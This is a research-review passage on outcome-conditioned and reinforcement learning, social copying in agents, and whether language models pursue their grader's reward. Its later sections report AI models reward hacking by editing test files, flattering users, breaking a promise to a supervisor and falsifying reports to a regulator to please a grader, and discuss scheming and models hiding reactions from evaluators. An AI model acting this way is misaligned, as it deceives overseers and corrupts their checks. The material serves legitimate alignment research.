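In 2022, two papers criticised the claim that Decision Transformers output optimal actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a safe option that always returns 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble averages −2.5 but returns 1 half the time. If the training data contain each option equally often, a third of the attempts that returned 1 used this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. In the paper's experiments, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best.

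The label "return of 1" covers both a certain payment and a lucky win, so the model never learns from it how much the unlucky gamblers lost. Paster and colleagues sort the attempts into groups that reveal nothing about luck, then label each attempt with its group's average return. A model trained on these labels averaged 1.0 in the gambling game. On the puzzle game 2048, with a maximum score of 1, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary labels. This method does take expected outcomes into account, but it calculates them before training the policy, which still learns only which action goes with which label.

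Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that asking for a high return gives a near-optimal policy under certain conditions, mainly that actions have nearly certain results and the requested return is common enough in the data. They also show how badly it can fail otherwise. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often. One always returns 0.9, and the other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns 0. A model asked for a return of 1 will always choose the second action, so its average return will be 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the data.

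Asking for 0.9 would fix that example, but it wouldn't help in another of theirs. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of attempts, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all attempts, so a model that imitates the successes chooses the two actions equally often. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model succeeds only 50% of the time when 90% is possible. By Russo's theorem, it is a large improvement over the old policy, which succeeded 18% of the time. These judgements are compatible, because one round of imitating success improves the policy but may leave it far from optimal.

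Brandfonbrener and colleagues also point out that return conditioning generally can't combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine attempts in this way.

### Repeating the process

These criticisms mainly concern training on a fixed set of attempts. If developers collect new attempts with the improved policy and train again, the success rate in the last example rises from 50% to 82%, and then to 89% after another round. Russo left open whether repeated rounds always lead to the best policy.

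In October 2026, Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that they do under these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- Every update uses the exact values in the formula, with no sampling error and no error in training the network.
- The expected total reward is finite and well defined under every policy, which rules out tasks where an agent could collect rewards in an endless loop.
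- The starting policy has a positive expected reward in every situation before the task ends.

The process then approaches the best performance possible with the actions the starting policy sometimes takes. Any action the starting policy never takes stays at probability zero.

Convergence can be slow. With two methods, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by the ratio of their success rates. If the model starts by choosing both equally often, success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 lead it to choose the better method 94% of the time after two rounds, but with rates of 0.495 and 0.505 it takes 110 rounds to reach 90%. For a single decision, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows no faster than log(1/ε), but the multiplier becomes very large when the two best options are nearly equal. For tasks with many steps, where later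 rewards count for less, their upper limit on the number of rounds is proportional to (1/ε)ᵖ, and p can be arbitrarily large. Standard methods that calculate the best action directly need far fewer rounds. Brun and Sun see the slowness as partly an advantage, because it avoids sudden changes in the policy.

Real training doesn't meet the condition about exact values. Suppose a model uses its best method once in a thousand attempts, and the developers sample 500 attempts per round. The method has a 61% chance of not appearing in a given round. When it doesn't appear, training on the other successes will tend to make it rarer, whereas the exact formula would have made it more common.

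### What the trained policy does with outcomes

Russo's theorem describes the probabilities that perfect training would produce, and very different networks can have the same probabilities. After the first round in the database example, one network might pick Y 80% of the time without representing success or failure. Another might estimate both success rates and choose each method in proportion to its estimate. Both fit the accepted attempts equally well, so the theorem establishes training-level optimisation but not internal optimisation. A warning that Y now corrupts files, like the one in the earlier table of tests, should make only the second network use X more often.

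An expected-utility maximiser that knew the success rates would always use Y, so the policy doesn't behave like one after a single round. It resembles one only after many rounds, and the first network could also reach that point by picking Y more and more often.

A Decision Transformer only needs to have learned which method usually went with each outcome, and the user chooses the outcome. It may still look more like an internal optimiser, since its actions depend on that choice. Trained on all 1,000 attempts, it would use Y 80% of the time when asked for a success, and X 80% of the time when asked for a failure, because 400 of the 500 failures came from X.

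The theorem also doesn't imply that the model will copy successful peers when deployed. The model in the example never saw a peer's work, so its training didn't reward any particular way of responding to it. If the attempts had included a file of teammates' results, the effect of training would have depended on how often copying led to success. Suppose the model copied teammates with accepted work in half of its attempts, and succeeded in 80% of those attempts and 20% of the others. One round of training would then raise its rate of copying from 50% to 80%. If the success rates had been reversed, the same training would have lowered the rate of copying to 20%.

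## Copying rules that emerge from reinforcement learning

A network can learn a copying rule on its own if copying earns it reward. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) had 100 agents search for a good string of 15 zeros and ones. A randomly generated landscape gave each string a payoff of up to 100. Each digit's contribution depended on several others, so the landscape had many separate peaks.

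At each of 200 steps, an agent saw the strings and payoffs of three random peers, how common each string was, and how the payoffs ranked. These inputs had no labels, so the network had to learn which numbers were payoffs. All 100 agents ran the same network, but training rewarded each agent for its own payoff. Every round of training used a new landscape, because a network trained on only one or ten landscapes learned a particular solution instead of a general rule.

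To identify the rule, Ha and Jeong took the network out of the group and gave it invented observations. In some of these, two peers had the same string and the third had a better one, which separates copying the majority from copying the successful. The network went through four stages:

1. For roughly the first 1,500 rounds of training, it produced random strings.
2. It then copied the most common string among its peers.
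3. From about round 2,500, it copied the string with the highest payoff.
4. After round 3,000, it began to compare that payoff with its own. The final network copied the best peer if that peer was doing better than it was, and otherwise searched at random.

The final network earned 83.0 on average. The best of twelve hand-written rules worked in nearly the same way and earned 77.5. Ha and Jeong suspect that majority copying came first because the inputs included each string's frequency. Learning took longer without that input. On a smoother landscape, where a majority-based rule was the best of the twelve, the network still ended up copying the best peer and earned more than that rule.

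The agent could have produced these results without planning for the long term or realising that nobody will find better strings if everyone copies, although the paper describes it as doing both. The network had no memory and based each choice only on its input at that step. But training credited each choice with later payoffs, including those from strings that spread after someone found them by chance. The algorithm could therefore strengthen random search without the network predicting any of its benefits.

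The final rule also doesn't show whether the network weighs outcomes. In this landscape, a copied string gives the copier exactly the payoff it gave the peer, so comparing the two displayed payoffs is equivalent to comparing the outcomes of copying and of keeping one's own string. Payoffs that depended partly on luck would help to distinguish these two comparisons, as they did for imitate-the-best.

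### Learning to follow an expert

Reward alone is not always enough to produce copying. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) placed novices on a grid with experts. Each agent had to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order. It got 1 point for the first goal it reached and for each later goal in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for each mistake. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards and went back to red after a mistake, so novices could see who was doing well.

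With ordinary reinforcement learning, every novice learned to stop after the first goal, even with experts around. The update rule explains why. In its basic form, it is

change in weights ∝ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

where ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Rₜ is the reward the agent earned afterwards. If a novice watches an expert do something useful but earns nothing itself in that attempt, every Rₜ is zero and the weights stay the same.

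Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict what it would see next. To do this well, it had to anticipate the experts' moves, although nothing in the task rewarded copying them. Most of these novices earned more reward than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the goals and was penalised for its mistakes, then followed it once the correct order was clear. The novices seem to have compared outcomes, but a rule such as "follow blue agents" might produce the same behaviour. Experimenters could check by giving the successful expert a colour other than blue.

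The training conditions affected how much the novices relied on others. When mistakes carried no penalty, they didn't learn to rely on experts. When the experts were imperfect, novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they beat the experts in only one run in five. The novices that learned to follow experts also followed new ones through a maze they had never seen, so they had learned more than particular routes.

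The prediction task doesn't always help. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), it made agents worse in almost all cases. But none of the agents in that comparison was an expert, so they probably had little to gain from predicting one another.

### When the expert leaves or is wrong

Ndousse and colleagues followed one novice through training and repeatedly tested it without experts. At first it could solve the three-goal game alone. After about 500,000 attempts it depended on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. The researchers call this behaviour safe but conservative.

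Refusing to explore would also be a mistake for an agent that knew the rules. Three goals allow only two orders. After the free point for the first goal, guessing the next one gains 1 or loses 1.5 with equal probability, an average loss of 0.25. Either result reveals the order, so reaching one more goal would more than make up for that average loss. The novice's refusal therefore looks more like a habit from training than the result of comparing outcomes, unless the novice had never learned how the orders work. Ndousse and colleagues ended the novice's dependence on experts by removing them from 75% of the training attempts. The novice then did better alone than agents that had always trained alone, and still followed experts when they were present.

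At Google DeepMind, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built a three-dimensional version of the game with at least four goals. Their network had a memory, and during training the expert came and went at random. They measured how much an agent gained from the expert with

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, never, or for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert scores 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores 0.75, and one that also remembers the route scores 1.

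In a small, empty world, this measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The measure later fell towards 0 while the agent's own score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by trying goals. Agents trained without an expert never learned to find the order this way. So copying can be a stage in learning to act without copying.

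For more complex worlds, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a curriculum that made the worlds harder whenever the agent was copying well. This kept the measure of copying between about 0.75 and 0.85, where the agent still relied on the expert. The resulting agent remembered a route long after the expert had left. Each game rewarded a route in either direction, but in 1,000 trials every lap the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

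When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had gone, although it lost a point for each wrong goal. A score-maximising agent that detected the penalties should have tried another route, and a four-goal game has only two others. The agent in the small world had learned from the results of its own attempts, so the game evidently provided enough feedback. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to training with near-perfect experts, and suggest adding experts that make mistakes or have different goals. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) similarly adds random errors to an expert's behaviour during training so that agents learn to copy selectively.

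An agent does not have to plan to perform well after the expert leaves. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated agents programmed to learn the values of actions from an expert's behaviour. These agents still performed well without the expert, including those with no model of their environment to plan with.

### Answers computed in advance

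Bhoopchand and colleagues say that their method amortises imitation. In amortised optimisation, training uses a lot of computation on many problems, and the network can then respond to a similar problem with little computation by retrieving what it has learned.

A learned copying rule can look like optimisation or habit. In the earlier example with the database manual, the best policy was to copy a majority of at least four teammates and otherwise read the manual for a penalty of 0.1. Reinforcement learning on thousands of such files could produce this policy in a network that never estimates how accurate the teammates are. As long as the files stay similar, the network's choices will match those of an agent that explicitly maximises expected reward.

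If the teammates' accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, they are right only 73% of the time even when all five agree, so the agent should always read the manual and earn 0.9. The network will still copy large majorities and average 0.81. A maximiser would change its policy if told about the drop, but a notice would probably not help the network unless its training files had included such notices. If they had, and accuracy had varied, the network could have learned a suitable threshold for each level of accuracy and would pass this test too.

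A stored action for each kind of file would be a habit, but a network that stores estimates of each action's reward still has to compare them when it chooses.

One of Ha and Jeong's networks, trained on a landscape that changed every 50 steps, copied each digit of a better string with probability 0.994. Another, trained for longer periods on a smoother landscape, did so with probability 0.927. If errors in different digits are independent, the first network copies all 15 digits correctly about 92% of the time and the second 32%. Each did well in its own environment and much worse in the other's. This drop doesn't show that the networks copied out of habit. Without memory, they had little chance of noticing the move, and a maximiser that was equally unaware would also have kept its old copying rate. To test for habit, an experimenter would have to tell the agent what had changed.

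Amortised training can also approximate ideal statistical reasoning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biologist who finds three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. If species' mean lengths average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of about 13.8 cm.

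To train a network for this task, one simulates many species and adjusts the weights Θ to increase the average of

log q(next length | lengths so far, Θ)

where q is the probability the network assigned to the length that came next. On average, no method scores higher than Bayes' rule, so training pushes the network towards the same predictions. The finished network can handle a new species without changing its weights. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the best weights, but in practice such networks often come close. They come close only for the kinds of species used in training, though. On an island where species average 20 cm, the best estimate from the same three insects would be 15.1 cm, but the network would still predict 13.8.

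A network may also learn a simple rule because its complexity is limited. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained networks to choose ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. They penalised the networks for moving far from a starting assumption that favoured simple functions. Under a heavy penalty, the networks' choices depended mainly on which option had the higher estimated payoff. With a lighter penalty, the networks came closer to the strategy of an unrestricted network and performed better.

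This family of networks described 42 of 44 people much better than the rule of always choosing the higher estimate, and different people matched different penalties. Mathematically, a heavier penalty is equivalent to assuming the network has had less data. An agent that has rarely seen a majority go wrong might keep a plain majority rule for the same reason.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

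A language model can also respond to rewards listed in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. Algorithm Distillation, a 2022 method, produced this ability by training networks on records of another algorithm's learning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) note that such work on networks trained from scratch used restricted environments. They tested Google's Gemma 2 language models on the bandit problem, a standard task in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payoffs.

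In one test with ten buttons, the prompt listed a series of random presses and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time, not far above the 10% of cases in which the repeated button would be the best by chance.

The small model's choices resemble majority copying, but the prompt contained no peers to copy. A tendency to repeat text in the prompt would explain this result, as it explained why other small models repeated failed calls. If such a model followed the majority in a shared file, an experimenter would need to check whether it would also follow the majority in a list of its own past choices.

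The larger model had a different weakness. In 50 presses, it tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average and mostly kept to the best one it had found. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first, it performed almost as well as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average payoff, so it could evidently use results once it had them. In a team, such a model might make good use of the results in a shared file but neglect methods that no teammate had tried.

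They also asked this model to calculate the UCB scores itself and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time, so its written calculations evidently didn't determine most of these choices.

Reinforcement learning reduced the small model's bias towards frequent buttons. When the prompt contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the frequent button in 35% of cases, down from 70%, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, because networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour have a similar bias.

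Training the small model to imitate UCB's choices made it perform about as well as UCB. Good scores on a familiar problem therefore don't show whether a network has learned to weigh payoffs or reproduces the choices of an algorithm that does. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that imitation and reinforcement learning both improve language models on bandits, but the gains from reinforcement learning carry over better to other types of bandit.

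### Newer and reasoning models

Recent experiments have found other ways the prompt can make a model's choices follow the rewards less closely, though they did not isolate the effect of frequency. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models chose among three options named with either random strings or meaningful words. In one scenario the options were fields, and each field's yield never changed. The table shows regret, which is 0 for always choosing the best field, 1 for always choosing the worst, and 0.5 on average for choosing at random.

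| Model | Random names | "Highest" is the best field | "Highest" is the worst field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB, which doesn't use names, scored 0.15. With random names, two of the models matched it. Misleading names led Qwen and OLMo to do worse than random choice, although trying each field once would have revealed the best one. Gemini was much less affected, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task with misleading product descriptions.

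A model that follows a misleading name may still be comparing outcomes. A field called "Highest" is usually the best one, so a model might accept a poor yield from it because it expects the others to be even lower. But the models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which made all the rewards negative but left their ranking and differences unchanged. They think the models expect positive rewards because rewards in the training text are usually positive. An agent reading a shared file might similarly respond to how a score looks as well as to what it implies about a method.

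*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and an ideal player would succeed in 67.8%. The best language models did about as well as people.

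Across eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, reasoning reduced losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 sampled almost independently of what it had seen. After 15 rounds of evidence, its final choice of button had a 52% chance of being the biased one, compared with 80% with extended reasoning. A model's sensitivity to evidence can therefore change with its reasoning setting even when its weights don't, so the results of a copying test in one setting may not apply to the other.

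### Evidence from inside these networks

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a probe on their agent's memory and found a single neuron whose activity showed whether an expert was present. Another neuron was active whenever the agent was inside a goal, whether or not it was following an expert or had earned a reward. A network needs such information to follow someone and remember the route, whether it follows out of habit or because it compares outcomes. To find evidence of a comparison, researchers would have to locate and alter the expected rewards of following and exploring, as in the experiment proposed earlier for the success rate of X.

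Guiomar and colleagues came closer to this with gpt-oss-20b. They fitted a model of evidence and choice to its behaviour and found that its internal activity changed from round to round as the fitted model predicted. This suggests that the network keeps track of which button is probably biased. The measurements alone don't show that this activity determines its choice. The game also had no peers, so it is unclear whether the network would treat a teammate's choice as evidence or simply repeat it.

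## Whether trained models pursue the reward signal

A model trained on a grader's scores may repeat the kind of work that scored well, or it may work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Training can reward both equally. In the database example, suppose only good migrations passed the checking program during training. Three models would then do the same work: one that has learned the steps of a good migration, one that aims to keep the records intact, and one that aims for acceptance. Once they learn that the program checks only the log format, only the third has a reason to write a correctly formatted log and skip the migration.

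*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score highly, or even reward hack (get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task), without being a reward-seeker. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent with no concept of a grader learned to circle and crash into targets for points without ever finishing the race. By contrast, a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training was asked for an odd number but found a note in the prompt about a grader that rewarded even ones, and its reasoning explicitly gave priority to the grader.

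### Reward does not automatically become a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not optimise reward. He based this on how reward works during training. In the basic update rule given earlier, reward is a number that multiplies the change in the weights, and the network need not receive it as an input. A reward for a good migration strengthens whatever computations led to that migration. If those computations concerned tables and log files, the model gets better at handling tables and log files. Training strengthens computations aimed at getting reward only if the model already had them and they influenced its actions.

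Turner argues that developers who select policies for high reward will not necessarily get policies that pursue reward. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, which in this example includes intact records.

Turner's argument shows that we can't infer that a model pursues reward just because it was trained on reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. The argument is weaker for language models than for agents trained from scratch. Language models are trained on text about graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point.

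*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from reward and choosing actions. A deployed model with fixed weights still chooses actions, but the reward it earns can no longer change it. If it still tries to please graders, it must have acquired that aim during training, as it would any other.

### Why training might favour reward-seekers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, agrees that the training method doesn't settle whether a model wants reward, but considers it a natural hypothesis. He gives two reasons:

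1. A model that understands how developers train it and aims for reward will tend to get high reward.
2. A model whose aim can easily come apart from reward will sometimes lose reward by pursuing that aim, and developers can look for such cases and penalise them. Curiosity is his example.

If both are true, training should push models towards aims close to reward. Carlsmith compares a reward-seeker to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than for good products.

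The second reason is weak against a model that pursues exactly what the grader is supposed to measure. An engineer who cares about the product also gets good reviews if the reviewers judge products well. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grading is flawed, or where guessing what the grader checks saves effort. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 66% of those, compared with 60% of the others. Each round of exact success conditioning then multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.1, so after 49 rounds it appears in more than half of attempts. If the success rates are equal, it stays at 1%.

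That calculation keeps both success rates fixed, although a model also gets better at its tasks as it trains. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model that includes this. On each task,

expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, r is its expected reward when it does, and l is its expected reward when it doesn't. The last of these is called local skill, because it consists of knowing how to do that particular task.

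Suppose a model thinks about the grader with probability p and succeeds at rate r when it does, and otherwise relies on local skill, which succeeds at rate l. If training follows the gradient of expected success, the gradient is p(1 − p)(r − l) for the log-odds of p and (1 − p)l(1 − l) for the log-odds of l. With p = 0.01, r = 0.8 and l = 0.5, these are about 0.003 and 0.25, so local skill improves over 80 times as fast and may catch up with r before reward-seeking becomes common. Now suppose there are 100 such tasks, and that the tendency to think about the grader transfers completely between tasks while local skill doesn't transfer at all. The gradients for p then add up to about 0.3, more than the 0.25 for each local skill. Varied training can therefore favour reward-seeking even if no single task would. The rarer the tendency is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

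The result depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and carrying over to other tasks better than other skills do. Commenters on the post question both assumptions, because thinking about the grader might help only a model that can already do the task, and arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes measuring the initial advantage and the carry-over in small trained models before applying the theory to large ones.

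Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris reached a related conclusion in 2025 with their behavioural selection model. They considered what patterns of thought lead an AI model to act in ways that preserve those patterns through training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of AI model that can do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers value reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers seek reward now to gain power later for some other goal. Kludges have a collection of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases or flattering the user.

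All three would behave alike in training, so the selection argument explains how a reward-seeker could arise but does not rule out the others. A kludge is close to what this report calls a set of habits. It might cheat constantly in familiar ways but would be unlikely to find a very different way to gain approval when circumstances changed.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs about the grader. Reading the models' reasoning would have been easier, but the o3 versions sometimes took actions aimed at the grader without writing about it, and a model can also write about the grader and then do something else. When the prompt states the grader's preference, however, models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users because it expected the graders to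 reward that. In another, a model treated the grader's preference as a trap.

They therefore trained the beliefs into the weights. For each comparison they took these steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another party wants the opposite.
2. A language model turned each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as company memos, news articles and training manuals.
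3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style.

The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or which of two ways to build a list. The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. The documents described what each party wanted or the law required, but never how AI models behaved, so the tested model had no behaviour to imitate.

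An earlier version of the experiment with only one party failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required one style. The model inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to please users might treat a grader's preference as evidence of what users like. Giving the parties opposing preferences removes that explanation.

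For a style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of answers that use f, and logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A model with a fixed habit uses the style equally often in both copies and scores zero. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful because a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can't become much more common.

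To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please in every comparison. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often it used one style by 81 percentage points.

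On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version's training rather than to the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its aim least well. That is plausible, but the measure has not yet been shown to detect loyalty to users reliably. All three versions learned from a fairly small set of examples, so their aims may be shallower than those that develop over a long period of reinforcement learning.

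### A broken promise

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a run in the development of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever party the grader opposed. In comparisons without the grader, the gap changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the increase.

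Another experiment tested honesty, because style choices are harmless. An agent needed a restricted file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise in about 300 runs per condition.

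| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Odds in the first case relative to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions, against the leadership's wishes. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the agent could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

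The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it read any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards completion, so these figures don't mean that it started lying because it learned that lying pays. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is because all the documents discuss honesty and so bring it to mind. That possibility makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it is less likely to explain the difference between two copies that had both read a great deal about honesty.

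The last experiment used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the grader. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted towards the grader on one style choice in short Python tasks, how to build a list. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the exploits, and how a program builds a list has no bearing on editing test files. A habit of editing tests would not have produced this change alone, so the training probably also made the models more responsive to graders in general.

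All the o3 results come from a single run without safety training, so they don't show how often the released model would behave this way. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked. Another model that showed no gap might not be a reward-seeker, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide their reaction to it.

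The method also doesn't show why a model wants approval. In Carlsmith's comparison, one engineer wants good reviews for their own sake, and another wants them to get a raise. Both would change their work if the reviewers' taste changed. An experimenter could try to separate the two motives by making a model believe that nobody will ever retrain it or act on its score. A model that had sought approval to avoid being modified would no longer have that reason to seek it, while a model that values approval itself would continue.

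### Reward hacking during training

Some reward hacking looks more like a poorly chosen habit than pursuit of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a 2017 set of small grid puzzles into text for language models. In some of the puzzles, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The prompt listed the possible moves but didn't explain the goal.

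In one puzzle, a boat is supposed to go round a circuit and gets reward for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini often stepped on and off the same tile, and in one run it continued after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It averaged 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the circuit and averaged 24.1. GPT-5-mini exploited the flaw in the reward but did worse even on the visible reward, which a competent reward-seeker would have tried to increase.

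In another puzzle, taking a shortcut reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that tracked its supervisor should have treated the two cases differently, although these models may not have understood what the supervisor's presence meant.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training raised that reward but left the hidden score unchanged or lowered it. The models started with strategies that already earned some reward, and settled on them before finding the safe ones. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise feedback on individual steps didn't solve the problem. This fits Turner's account well, since training can strengthen a strategy that already works without giving the model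 any concept of a grader.

Hacking that spreads between very different tasks is harder to explain as a narrow habit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, such as agreeing with users to please them, from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Tricks with test files don't help a model flatter someone, so the spread needs a broader explanation. An aim of pleasing graders would explain it, but so would a general loss of concern for doing tasks properly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking also carried over to harder programming problems, but that is a much smaller change of task, because similar tricks may work there.

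Explicit awareness of a shortcut also doesn't settle whether a model pursues the reward signal, because an agent can know that it is using a shortcut and still have no view about who is grading it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two automated judges had both classified as reward hacking. In 59% of these runs, the agent's own text identified a specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 43%, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.

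A model's stated reasons may depend as much on its earlier training as on the reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including rules against gaming evaluations and against helping people cause harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules. On coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained to follow the rules also learned to cheat.

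In a separate experiment, a grader rewarded harmful answers if the request was written as a mathematics problem, and penalised them otherwise. After training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of requests in this form, up from 8%, and the models with the rules eventually reached about the same rate. But these models first argued that the rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Similar rewards produced similar behaviour with different explanations, so the explanations are a poor guide to what the training changed.

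Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader and suppressed its influence while the model worked. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which indicates that the model had been using the representation to earn reward.

### Following the grader and maximising expected utility

The experiments on beliefs are evidence against a fixed habit on the tasks they used, because a model that always writes loops, or always finishes its task, would do so whatever it believed about the grader. But the results are compatible with a more flexible habit of recalling what the grader rewards and doing it. A model with this habit would represent the grader and count as a reward-seeker, even though it would not compare the outcomes of different actions.

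In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint does seem to have compared outcomes. The model considered admitting to the supervisor that it couldn't finish, predicted that the tests would then fail and that the grader would mark the work as a failure, and decided to break the promise. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and the written prediction may not have caused the decision.

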